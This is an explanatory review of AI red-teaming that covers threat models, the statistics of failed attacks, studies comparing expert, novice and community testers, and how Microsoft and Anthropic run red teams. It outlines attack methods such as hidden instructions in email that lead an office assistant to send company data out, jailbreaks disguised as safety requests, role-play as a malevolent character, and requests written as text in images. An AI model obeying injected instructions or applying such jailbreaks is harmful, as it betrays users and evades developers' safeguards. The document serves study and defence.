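# Expertise and timing in AI red-teaming

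## What is AI red-teaming, and what does a red team need to know?

AI red-teaming is structured adversarial testing of an AI model or system to find harmful behaviour, weaknesses or dangerous capabilities. Most often, a tester tries to make a chatbot do something its developer tried to prevent, adapting each new request to the chatbot's last answer. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) draws on 26 interviews and three public events and finds four steps in most exercises. An organiser gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system and invites them to draw out undesirable behaviour. Someone then analyses the results to repair the system and test later models.

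Official definitions are wider. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 defined red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and with the developer's help, and it counted discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour among the flaws. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also includes the data, infrastructure and applications around a model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) objects that the order does not say who besides the developer should test, with what resources, for which harms, or what anyone should do with the results.

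### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours in "red team" and "blue team" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. In Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators attack classified systems as an enemy would. The people who build and repair the defences became known as the blue team.

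Red teams were testing machine-learning systems before ChatGPT existed. In October 2020 Microsoft and the non-profit MITRE, with eleven other organisations, published a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The term "red-teaming" reached a wider public only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In August 2023 visitors to DEF CON, a large hacker conference, attacked leading developers' language models at a public event.

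Majumdar and colleagues think red-teaming lost something when it moved from the military to AI. A military red team attacked a plan, including its assumptions, before anyone acted on it, whereas an AI red team usually receives a system that somebody has already built. Singh and colleagues heard a similar complaint from practitioners with earlier red-team experience, who felt that calling interactive prompting "red-teaming" ignored lessons from other fields.

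Red-teaming also differs from benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, scored the same way for every model, which makes results comparable but leaves no room to follow up an odd answer. A red team can pursue such answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this freedom to adapt to the system at hand as red-teaming's main advantage over a benchmark.

In a penetration test, security specialists try to find vulnerabilities in a computer system. In security, red-teaming starts with a model of an adversary and identifies weaknesses from that adversary's point of view, though the distinction between the two is less clear in AI. An audit checks a system or organisation against a standard. Feffer and colleagues repeat an older warning from security researchers against treating a red-team exercise as an audit, because people may then share less about possible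 vulnerabilities.

### Threat models, and what a failed attack proves

A threat model states who might cause harm, what they want, what they can do and which part of the system they would use. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, explains the idea with the example of a bank that hires a red team to test its vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who could talk a clerk into opening the door, it gives the team personnel files. A team with the wrong equipment may fail to get in and lead the bank to believe, wrongly, that its vault is secure.

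Two of CSET's examples come from real exercises on language models. In one, an office assistant can read and send email and has access to company data. An attacker hides instructions in a message, and the assistant follows them and sends the data out. In the other, nobody means any harm, but a general chatbot gives false legal advice to someone with no legal training, who acts on it and is fined. A team set up to test for the email attack could spend a month sending malicious messages and never check the assistant's legal advice. The threat model therefore affects what a team tests. It also determines what counts as a failure, since the same advice might be harmless if a solicitor were reading it.

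One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks prove much less. Suppose a team makes n independent attempts of one kind, each with the same probability p of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n. After 300 failures, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that attempts of that kind succeed less than about 1% of the time. If the true rate were one in a thousand, an attacker who used a script to make ten thousand attempts would still expect ten successes. The calculation also covers only the kind of attempt that the team made.

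According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an exercise that identifies no risks does not show that the risks are low, because bugs often evade detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much the instructions alone can change the result. They kept one attacking language model, varied its instructions and ran 22,500 attacks against five models. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. The attackers were machines, so the size of the effect for people is unknown. Feffer, Qian and colleagues conclude that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that nobody was asked to look for, which holds whatever the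 exact figure.

### The kinds of knowledge

The knowledge a red team needs depends on its threat model. Most people picture attack skill, the practical ability to get past a developer's safeguards, which is separate from knowledge of a subject. In 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to find out how much its model could help someone cause biological harm. It first had to teach them how to jailbreak the model, that is, to find inputs that get it to do what its safeguards should prevent.

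Knowing how developers train models can help testers decide where to start looking for weaknesses. For example, some attacks work because safety training covered rare languages or ciphers much less thoroughly than common languages.

Domain knowledge matters most for judging the model's answers. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. One pointed out that a model may answer a request for bomb-making instructions with fiction that would never work. Another said that judging an answer about poison gas takes a professional. Without that expertise, a team that counts how often the model complied can't tell how many of those answers were dangerous.

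Knowing the likely adversaries keeps a red team's tests realistic. In Anthropic's biosecurity work, domain experts also identified the barriers that currently stop people from doing harm, so that the tests could show whether the model lowered them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams should borrow more from computer security, where red teams have established methods for imitating realistic attackers and formal rules on what testers may do. Majumdar and colleagues add that real attackers are often less sophisticated than the ones in academic papers.

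Language and culture are harder to treat as a technical matter. A Korean participant in the interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues noted that an opening like "that's a good question" is normal in English but sounds strange in Korean, so a model can be fluent in a language and still converse unnaturally. A foreign researcher had trouble deciding whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked.

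A red team can also draw on the experience of people the system affects. Singh and colleagues describe exercises and studies with local election officials, people with disabilities and community organisations. These testers may have no skill at attacking systems, but they know which questions people like them ask and which answers would cause harm in their situation.

Few people know all this. Majumdar and colleagues say that most company employees who red-team have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters.

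### Depth, breadth and a medical chatbot

A red team's depth is how far it can pursue one risk, and its breadth is how many risks, languages, user groups and attack types it can cover. Anthropic's 150 hours on biology gave it depth. OpenAI went for breadth with GPT-4, recruiting 41 outside researchers and professionals whose backgrounds ranged from nuclear risks to education. When hours are fixed, more depth means less breadth. A team with 300 hours can spend 100 on each of three risks or ten on each of thirty.

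A team can have deep expertise and still miss most of the problem. In an invented case, a company offers a medical-advice chatbot in English, Spanish and Vietnamese, and asks a group of security engineers to red-team it. The engineers are good at attacking systems, know how developers train models and understand data thieves, but they speak only English. In the grid below, "filled" means the engineers have the knowledge, "empty" means the risk calls for knowledge nobody on the team has, and a dash means the risk hardly calls for that knowledge.

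| Risk | Attack skill | Model training | Medicine | Likely adversaries | Language and culture | Patients' experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bot reveals someone's health records | filled | filled | – | filled | English only | empty |
| A user gets past its refusals and obtains advice on misusing drugs | filled | filled | empty | empty | English only | empty |
| The bot gives an honest user a wrong dose | – | filled | empty | – | English only | empty |
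| The bot fails to recognise an emergency | – | filled | empty | – | English only | empty |
| Advice differs between languages | – | filled | empty | – | empty | empty |

Of the 23 cells that matter, the engineers completely fill eight, fill four in only one of three languages, and leave eleven empty. The top row is nearly complete, and the team would probably write a good report on it. Even there, engineers think of a thief on the network, and a patient might add the risk of a husband who uses the same phone.

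The wrong dose is the worst gap because the engineers would mistake a fluent, confident answer about a child's medicine for a correct one. They could run their tests through a translation program, but they would then be judging the tone and sense of the Vietnamese answers from a machine translation.

A model can answer the same question differently in different languages. One researcher told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues in an interview that he had asked a model whether long use of a mobile phone would affect his eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, and warned that he would inevitably ruin his vision. The Chinese answer dismissed the worry and encouraged him to carry on. A team working only in English would have missed the Chinese answer, but this is one anecdote about one question and doesn't show how common the problem is.

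One Spanish-speaking doctor would improve the grid more than five further engineers.

### The stages of a system's life

What a team needs to know also depends on when it tests. At the design stage, the team has only a plan to examine, and the useful questions are whether the task needs AI at all and who might misuse the result. A base model has finished its main training run but has not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Post-training is the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, including those refusals. An integrated product is the model inside an application, together with its filters, tools and data.

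Pre-release testing examines the version the developer intends to ship. Internal use by the developer's own staff may begin well before this testing does, and the public gets access to the model at release.

These stages overlap, and people divide them differently. Majumdar and colleagues also count seven, but theirs run from inception through data collection to retirement. Terms vary too. Microsoft's account of testing GPT-4 for its Bing chatbot uses "base model" more loosely, to mean GPT-4 with no mitigations added by Microsoft. More than 20 specialists from law, policy, security and other fields explored that model freely. More than 50 later tested the chatbot itself in weekly rounds, starting from their colleagues' list of risks, and found new ones.

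### Who was red-teaming in 2024, and since

Bing Chat is one of six cases in the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues. The others are OpenAI's work on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its Gopher model, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the DEF CON event. The researchers found these cases through news stories and public reports, so the survey covers what organisations chose to disclose. It is still useful as a picture of practice at that time because it connects who tested with what they tested.

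Some organisations handpicked subject experts from inside or outside the company. Others used crowds of paid online workers or visitors to an event. DeepMind used language models to generate the attacks. Crowd testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and could reach the model only through its programming interface. Experts had looser limits on time and computing, and in two cases the red-teaming lasted six or seven months before release. When language models generated the attacks, the limits were the number of prompts and the computing power for further training.

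These arrangements affected which risks were tested. Crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to areas where harmful answers were easy to get, and risks that take longer to attack may have gone completely untested. Experts chose different risks and went into more detail, though the choice of experts partly determines which risks get tested. The automated attacks relied on classifiers trained on existing collections of offensive dialogue, so they looked for the kinds of offence already in those collections. None of the observed cases gave a crowd both ample time and an open brief, which might have prevented the focus on easy targets.

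In all six cases, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but the findings did not lead any developer to withhold its model. The survey found so little agreement on how to run a red-teaming exercise that it closes with a bank of questions for planning one.

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods for their 2026 study of instructions, of which 190 were automated and 38 manual. In an appendix, they sort some of the manual ones by the testers' expertise. They list nine under domain experts, four under expert red-teamers, two under crowdworkers and one under the general public, with one exercise in both expert groups. So domain experts are now common in published manual exercises, but the sorting covers only 15 of the 38, and a count of publications is a poor guide to what companies do in private.

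Interview studies, by contrast, found little involvement by experts from outside computer science. All 22 of the dataset practitioners who spoke to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from outside the field on red-teaming. Nineteen tested only single requests, not longer conversations. Most were academics, 15 of them doctoral students, so they don't represent the staff of a large developer. But gaps in their work can still spread when datasets are reused, and ten of the 22 had themselves reused existing datasets and adopted their definitions of harm. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people involved in red-teaming in China, including engineers, product managers and outsourced testers, but only one domain expert, who specialized in risk and crisis management.

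## Does greater expertise change what a red team finds?

The shortage of domain experts matters only if they would find something other testers miss. Few researchers have compared testers directly, and those few did not all measure the same thing.

Suppose two teams each make 100 attempts to get harmful answers from a medical chatbot. The first team gets 60, all mild insults produced by the same trick. The second gets eight, made up of five insults, two dangerous doses and a leaked health record. The first team's attack success rate is 60% and the second's is 8%, yet most hospitals would rather hear from the second team. Its findings are more severe, meaning that they could do more harm, and more varied, because they expose three different failures instead of one.

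Variety can also refer to the attacks. If ten tricks all produce the same insult, the red team has found ten attacks but only one failure. A developer may still want to know about all ten, since a fix that stops one trick can leave the others working.

The main evidence comes from a crowd exercise, a small user study, an experiment that matched testers to the groups concerned, a public competition and a government exercise in Asia. Most of it concerns models from 2022 to 2024. Developers have since changed those models' safeguards, so the comparisons between testers are now more useful than the success rates.

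### Attack skill

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 US crowdworkers for Anthropic and collected 38,961 attacks. Workers talked to a model, usually for one to four turns, and at each turn picked the more harmful of two replies. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of about 620 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30.

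Workers who make many attacks don't necessarily make good ones. Some filled in the same template for insults over and over, which paid well because Anthropic paid per set of five conversations. Ganguli and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate how effective each worker was, and found that some were particularly good at getting harmful replies. Because they had collected the attacks anonymously, they could not check whether the effective workers shared a background.

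Ganguli and colleagues measured workers' effectiveness with a second language model that scored replies for harm. The model was trained on the workers' own choices between pairs of replies, so a worker counted as effective if the replies were harmful by the crowd's standards. Those standards varied a lot. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 attacks for success, their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the ratings to a yes or no raised it to 0.49. The researchers also asked workers how harmful and how usable the replies were but got no clear signal, so their data show differences in success between workers but very little about severity.

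Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, compared novices with experts. They asked 92 ChatGPT users to rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking from one to ten. They classed the half who rated themselves five or lower as novices and the other half as experts. Everyone had unlimited attempts to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. Half of each group could ask ChatGPT for help with their prompts.

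Yu and colleagues graded every answer on a four-level scale that ran from a refusal to a detailed response. Experts reached the top two levels more often, and some novices got only refusals. Experts also had higher total scores, but these reflect patience as well as skill because people could stop whenever they liked. The researchers give no significance test for the difference between novices and experts. They did test whether ChatGPT's help had an effect and found no significant one.

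The two groups also worked differently. Of the 46 novices, 39 started by typing in the forbidden request, compared with 11 of the experts, and all of these direct requests failed. Most experts adapted jailbreaks that were already circulating online, often keeping the same key words. The novices wrote more varied prompts, perhaps because they had fewer examples in mind. One of their disguises, claiming to need the story to keep people safe, was not in the researchers' catalogue of known jailbreaks. Everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer.

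Expertise seems to have raised success and the level of detail, and it may have narrowed the range of attacks. I would put less weight on the loss of variety, because it is based on the researchers' reading of the prompts rather than a count, and all of those prompts exposed the same failure anyway. Calling the participants experts is also generous, since few rated themselves eight or higher and nearly two-thirds were 25 or younger. The study is weak evidence of how a professional would do against a current model.

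### Belonging to the group under attack

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested in *STAR* whether people who know a harm from having been its target make better red-teamers. They had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. A program wrote each tester's instructions by randomly combining details such as which rule to break and how aggressively to try. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group by race, gender or both. The researchers planned for members of that group to make half of these attacks and outsiders the other half.

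Belonging to the group made no significant difference to success. Insiders got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of attacks and outsiders in 29%. When breaking any rule counted as success, insiders succeeded in 41% of attacks and outsiders in 35% (p = 0.10). That p-value implies an approximate 95% confidence interval from an outsider lead of about one point to an insider lead of about 13. Insiders may therefore have a moderate advantage that the experiment was too small to confirm.

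Belonging to the group mattered more when people judged the conversations. Weidinger and colleagues normally had members of a group rate the conversations about it, but gave some conversations to outsiders for comparison. Insiders judged that the model had probably or definitely broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders in about 41%. For the stereotypes rule, the rates were 44% and 41%, which is not a significant difference. The outsiders' combined rate for the two rules is less reliable, because the paper gives it as 30% in the text and 38% or 39% in the tables, all of which are lower than the outsiders' rate for either rule alone.

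The written explanations suggest some reasons for the disagreement. Insiders more often objected when the model referred to their group indirectly or repeated a flattering stereotype, while outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. Outsiders were also more willing to excuse an answer that came with a disclaimer. A panel of only insiders would catch more hate speech by this measure, but it might miss some cases where the model leaves a user's prejudice unchallenged.

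A higher rate of objections isn't necessarily more accurate, because there is no independent answer to check it against. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark targets have a better claim to decide whether it is hateful, which is partly a moral argument. The comparison may also be flawed. Matched raters read in a note that members of a group are best placed to assess harm to it. If the mismatched raters didn't read the same note, it could account for some of the gap.

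A much larger disagreement appeared in a public competition on image generators. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) asked participants to find innocent-looking prompts that produce harmful pictures. Five professional safety raters then checked each entry. Participants labelled 821 images as sexually explicit, and at least three of the five raters gave that label to 769. Participants labelled 407 images as stereotyped or biased, but a majority of raters agreed on only three.

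Either the participants saw bias where there was none, or the raters missed bias that was there. Quaye and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because people's backgrounds influence what they see as a stereotype and the 14 raters were probably less diverse than the participants. They couldn't test this because they didn't collect participants' demographics. The scoring didn't penalise doubtful entries, so some overclaiming is likely too. But it gave points only when raters judged an image unsafe, so a participant who spotted a stereotype the raters didn't recognise would have earned little for it.

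### Language and culture

Some attacks in the competition also depended on cultural knowledge. Some participants asked for pictures of people breaking their religion's dietary rules. Others used phrases that look harmless to anyone who doesn't know their meaning in a particular culture. Quaye and colleagues had no category for these attacks and added one afterwards. Someone without the cultural knowledge would have had trouble thinking of the prompts, and might not have seen anything wrong with the pictures.

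In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) designed an exercise around this kind of knowledge. According to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies came to Singapore from nine countries. They tested four language models for cultural bias, in English and in a language of their region. In December, 308 people from seven countries took part in an online round.

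The specialists flagged 2,209 answers as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. The online participants flagged 3,104, of which the annotators accepted 1,887. Both acceptance rates are about 60%. These rates measure how often annotators agreed with a tester's judgement about the answers the tester chose to submit. They leave out attempts that weren't submitted, so they can't be used to work out how often attacks succeeded or whether the specialists did better than the public.

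Comparing accepted findings per person isn't fair either. The specialists averaged about 25 each and the online participants six, but the specialists worked together in person during a scheduled half-day challenge, after workshops where they had helped define the biases to look for. Online participants could log in at any time over twelve days, and some may have stayed only a few minutes. The online round also covered fewer countries and added Tamil.

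The specialists made their clearest contribution before testing started. IMDA had them choose the most important kinds of bias in each country, starting from the categories of an established benchmark. The Indian group added caste, which the benchmark did not include. Nobody asked generalists to draw up their own list, so they might have thought of caste too. But a team that used the benchmark's categories unchanged would not have been told to look for it.

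Attack skill mattered little in this exercise. The organisers told testers to behave like ordinary users, and 86% of the specialists' accepted findings needed only one prompt, although the scoring also encouraged single prompts. Questions with a flattering premise, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked especially well. Weidinger and colleagues' insiders had also been quicker to object to flattering stereotypes, which suggests that testers who look only for insults will miss much bias.

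Regional languages accounted for 69% of the specialists' accepted findings and English for 31%. IMDA attributes part of this gap to the testers' own command of each language, and comparing success rates would require the number of attempts in each language. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later round in which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested for a different risk, whether applications leak data. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that weaknesses were again more pronounced in regional languages than in English.

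Neither round compared native speakers with testers who relied on translation. The results are therefore evidence that failures exist in Thai or Malay, but only indirect evidence about which testers are best at finding them.

### Domain knowledge

None of these studies compares specialists and generalists in a professional subject such as medicine or chemistry using the same system, hours and task. Singapore's two rounds come closest, but they differed in too many other ways.

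Some of Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers asked the model how to make illegal drugs, but the researchers didn't know whether those workers knew enough chemistry to judge the answers. None of the nearly 39,000 attacks asked for malicious code, even though the models had learned from computer code. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that a group with more domain experts might have thought to ask for it, but they acknowledge that clearer instructions might have had the same effect.

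Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found successful kinds of attack that were absent from the crowd's data, such as asking the model to play a malevolent character. This suggests that people who know the system well can find attacks that others miss, but the evidence is anecdotal, and the staff may have had more time and freedom than the crowd.

Weidinger and colleagues had medical professionals rate the conversations on medical rules and fact-checkers rate those on public discourse. The deliberate mismatching covered only demographic groups, though, so the experiment doesn't show how often a layperson would have passed an answer that a doctor rejected. A hospital would want to know that rate for errors like the wrong dose in the earlier chatbot example.

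Domain knowledge also has a less visible effect on what a red team finds, because it shapes how the team defines harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that 20 of the 22 dataset practitioners they interviewed thought of red-teaming as a search through possible prompts. These 20 judged their work by attack success, how much of the prompt space they covered and how varied the prompts were. The other two thought of it as detecting content in predefined categories. Neither approach requires asking an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, what a harmful answer would be.

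Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also compared the definitions of harm in four widely used datasets and found that they differ. In one, an output is harmful if it violates the model's safety constraints. Another uses a standard list that includes violence, hate and self-harm. A third, built from the work of Anthropic's crowdworkers, defines harm by people's preferences between answers. A team that reuses that dataset is partly relying on the judgement of people whose expertise nobody recorded. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that practitioners tend to overlook who is using a system and in what setting, and they recommend involving domain experts in defining harm. This is sensible, but interviews can't show how much it would change what a red team finds.

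### What experts get besides expertise

In most published exercises, experts also have better working conditions. Among the exercises that Feffer and colleagues surveyed in 2024, crowdworkers had less than an hour per task, while some expert exercises lasted months. Time alone can produce a large difference. If two equally skilled testers each succeed in 2% of attempts, one who makes 20 attempts has a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, chance of at least one success, while one who makes 200 has a chance of about 98%. Anyone who compared only their final reports would think the second tester was much more skilled.

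Differences in access can mislead in the same way, such as when experts test a version of the model without its filters. Differences in instructions can too, as Feffer, Qian and colleagues found with automated attackers. If a biologist is briefed on dangerous pathogens and a crowdworker is asked to make the chatbot misbehave, their results will differ for reasons that have little to do with their education.

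Giving everyone the same task is the obvious remedy, but it can hide part of what experts are good at. Yu and colleagues set the request in advance, and Weidinger and colleagues set the rule and the target group. An expert's main advantage might be knowing which request or rule to worry about, and neither study gave participants much chance to use that knowledge. Weidinger and colleagues warn that tightly specified instructions may make it harder for specialists to use what they know.

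A better experiment would separate the effects of expertise on choosing risks to test, attacking the model and judging its answers. Researchers could recruit doctors and laypeople with similar attack skill and give both groups four hours with the same medical chatbot. Testers would spend half that time on an assigned list of risks and half on risks they chose themselves. A separate medical panel would then assess every conversation without knowing who had held it, merge duplicates and grade severity. If each group also judged the other's conversations, researchers could tell whether laypeople fail to elicit dangerous answers or elicit them without noticing.

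### Do diverse teams find more?

The argument for diverse teams is that testers with different backgrounds find different weaknesses. Suppose a chatbot has a technical gap in its filters and also repeats a caste slur in Hindi. A security engineer has an 80% chance of finding the gap and a 10% chance of finding the slur. A Hindi-speaking sociologist has a 10% chance of finding the gap and a 60% chance of finding the slur. If the testers work independently, the chance that a pair finds a weakness is one minus the chance that both miss it.

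| Team | Finds the gap | Finds the slur | Expected number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two engineers | 96% | 19% | 1.15 |
| Two sociologists | 19% | 84% | 1.03 |
| One of each | 82% | 64% | 1.46 |

The mixed pair finds the most, even though the sociologist is the weaker tester on average. The average individual success rate is 40% in the mixed pair and 45% in the pair of engineers. An organisation that picked testers by success rate alone would hire the second engineer and probably miss the slur.

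All of this depends on the two people being good at finding different things. If the sociologist had the same chance as the engineer of finding each problem, adding her would help no more than adding another engineer. Demographic diversity helps a team find more only to the extent that it brings different knowledge or habits of attack.

Weidinger and colleagues found that insiders and outsiders had similar success rates. This doesn't settle whether diverse teams are useful, because two groups can succeed equally often and still find different failures. Testing that would require listing the distinct failures each group found and measuring the overlap. The ratings are better evidence for diversity, because insider and outsider raters objected to different things in the conversations.

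In the other studies, novices wrote more varied jailbreaks than experts, competition participants used cultural knowledge that the organisers hadn't planned for, and Indian specialists added caste to the list. Each result suggests that a mixed team would cover more, but none of these studies compared a mixed team with a uniform one of the same size. The best-supported use of diversity is in judging answers, where Weidinger and colleagues did run a comparison.

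Recruiting many people does not guarantee variety either. In the image competition, 88 people submitted entries, but one enthusiast tried about 7,161 prompts and supplied roughly 37% of the submissions. Half of the contributors submitted three or fewer entries. Quaye and colleagues used only a sample of the enthusiast's entries to keep that person's habits from dominating the analysis.

Even large and quite different groups of red-teamers can neglect the same kind of request. Weidinger and colleagues compared conversations from their own testers, Anthropic's crowdworkers and visitors to DEF CON with real conversations in which users had flagged a model's behaviour as undesirable. Requests for advice and recommendations were the largest cluster in the flagged conversations, at about 30%, but made up less than 1.5% of each red-team collection. This suggests that the red-teamers spent little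 time on something people regularly ask a chatbot to do. The gap doesn't measure missed harm, because some users may have flagged answers that were merely unhelpful.

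## How do organisations recruit, train and keep red teamers?

An employer is unlikely to find one person who can attack models, knows medicine, speaks Vietnamese and has experience as a patient. Microsoft and Anthropic have each described having a core team that knows how to attack models and calls in specialists for particular risks. The two groups then have to learn from each other, and someone has to record what they find before people leave.

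Most of the evidence comes from the developers' own accounts, which don't compare this arrangement with any other. The research on testers' wellbeing is more independent but very small.

### A central team at Microsoft

Microsoft formally set up its AI Red Team in 2018, mainly to look for security flaws in older kinds of machine-learning system. By October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Microsoft employees, describes how the team works.

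At Microsoft, the red team finds weaknesses and the product teams fix them. The Office of Responsible AI helps define which outputs count as harmful, while other teams run standard safety benchmarks. This leaves the red team free to look for failures specific to one product. It can also try a trick that worked on one product against the next, which would be harder for testers who worked on only one.

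A red team starts with the damage a failure could do and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. The team narrows the search by considering what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that can't read encoded messages isn't worth attacking with encoded requests. The same language model poses more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction.

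The team describes every attack in the same terms: the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. In an email attack like the one CSET described, the actor is the person who hides the instructions, the weakness is that language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from data, and the impact is the loss of data. The actor can also be an ordinary user who means no harm. Where possible, the team labels its methods with terms from MITRE's public catalogues of attacks, so a new colleague can look them up.

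### What Microsoft's eight lessons rest on

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from this work and illustrate five of them with case studies.

| Lesson | Main support |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can do and where people use it | Observations from testing Microsoft's Phi-3 models, but no case study |
| Simple attacks are often enough | Case: a model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the same kind of request appeared as text on an image |
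| Red-teaming is not benchmarking | Case: the team connected a language model to speech software to build an automated scammer |
| Automation can cover more risks | A description of Microsoft's own tool, with no measured comparison |
| The human element is crucial | Case: testers played distressed users in conversations with a chatbot |
| Harms such as bias are widespread but hard to measure | Case: the team sent an image generator each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people shown |
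| Language models amplify old security risks and add new ones | Case: an outdated video component could have given attackers access to internal resources |
| The work of securing AI is never complete | Arguments about costs and regulation, plus experience of repeated testing and repair |

In the video case, which is the most concrete, the team found a known type of flaw, and the product team updated the component and isolated it from the network. But five cases chosen from more than 80 operations can't show how common each problem is. To support its claim about simple attacks, the paper also cites an outside study of 100 webpages that may have fooled a phishing detector. The pages' makers used tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo.

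Bullwinkel and colleagues base their lesson on human judgement partly on experience and partly on opinion. In several operations, their team needed specialists to assess answers that neither its own staff nor a language model could judge reliably. They name medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction as fields where specialist judgement matters, but don't say how often the specialists changed a verdict.

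Some of their evidence on culture counts against this. Microsoft post-trained its Phi-3.5 models only in English, yet refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The researchers say that languages with less training data need further study. They also claim that only people can assess the full range of interactions users might have with an AI system. That is plausible, but in their example they report no results from the conversations with distressed users and no comparison with a machine judge.

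### Teaching specialists and attackers to work together

Anthropic's biosecurity specialists had to learn to jailbreak the model, because specialists who can't get past its refusals may never see the answers they need to judge.

The specialists spent about 150 hours on the work over six months, or about six hours a week, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*. They used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that covered the public versions. This gave them a better view of what the model knew, but their results therefore don't show how much an ordinary user could have obtained. They found that leading models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. Because such findings are sensitive, Anthropic says the work requires trusted partners and strong information security.

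Anthropic also developed quantitative tests of the model's capabilities. Tests like these let a developer reuse a specialist's knowledge. For example, a pharmacist who catches a chatbot giving a wrong dose could write 20 similar questions with marking notes, and an engineer could run them on every later version. The developer would still need the pharmacist when a new model made a kind of mistake the notes didn't cover.

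Microsoft's red team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress. The guidelines give testers realistic scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky answers, and a list of possible harms to users, sorted by severity. A security engineer could then recognise some dangerous replies without a psychologist's help.

Specialists can also choose the targets. *Red Teaming Large Language Models* describes a 2024 health workshop whose organisers planned to start with clinicians' accounts of their experience and use them to pick which weaknesses to test. That suits an organisation that doesn't yet know which medical failures to worry about, whereas Anthropic already had a specific danger in mind.

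By March 2025 Anthropic had added controlled studies to its work with biosecurity specialists. Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* reports a small experiment in which novices planned tasks related to biological weapons, some with its newest model and others without any model. The model helped somewhat, but even the best plan produced with it contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Specialists who red-teamed the model reached mixed conclusions, and some saw improved knowledge of certain aspects of weaponisation. Developers have since released more capable models, so the experiment is now mainly useful as an example of how to use a comparison group to test whether a model helps beginners, which specialists can't determine just by questioning the model about what it knows.

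In a later post, Anthropic explains that it focused on biological weapons first because the consequences could be so severe. It has also advertised a job on a team that tests for extreme risks in biosecurity, cybersecurity and autonomy (a model's ability to act without human direction). The team now publishes on all three areas on Anthropic's research site, including a study of attacks on networks with dozens of computers.

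### Keeping a record that survives staff turnover

A prompt and a screenshot don't record enough about a finding. If a tester leaves, her successor also needs to know which version of the system she attacked, who she was pretending to be, why the answer was harmful and what the product team changed. If the system gave a wrong dose, for example, the record would include the correct dose and the doctor's reasoning. Microsoft's common terms for describing attacks cover much of this information.

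The record should also include how often an attack worked. Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so "it worked in 3 of 50 attempts" is more useful than "it worked". Without the success rate, a successor who tries the attack five times and fails might conclude that somebody has fixed the flaw, even though an attack with a true success rate of 6% would fail five times in a row about 73% of the time.

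Indicator's *How to Red Team an AI Tool for Safety*, a guide for beginners, suggests that testers build a library of prompts, explore the system and then sort their successes into "failure archetypes", or recurring kinds of failure. This helps them generalise from individual findings. For example, a team that files a wrong paracetamol dose for a child under "gives adult advice about a child" will know to check other medicines too, while filing it under "paracetamol" would probably lead to a narrower test.

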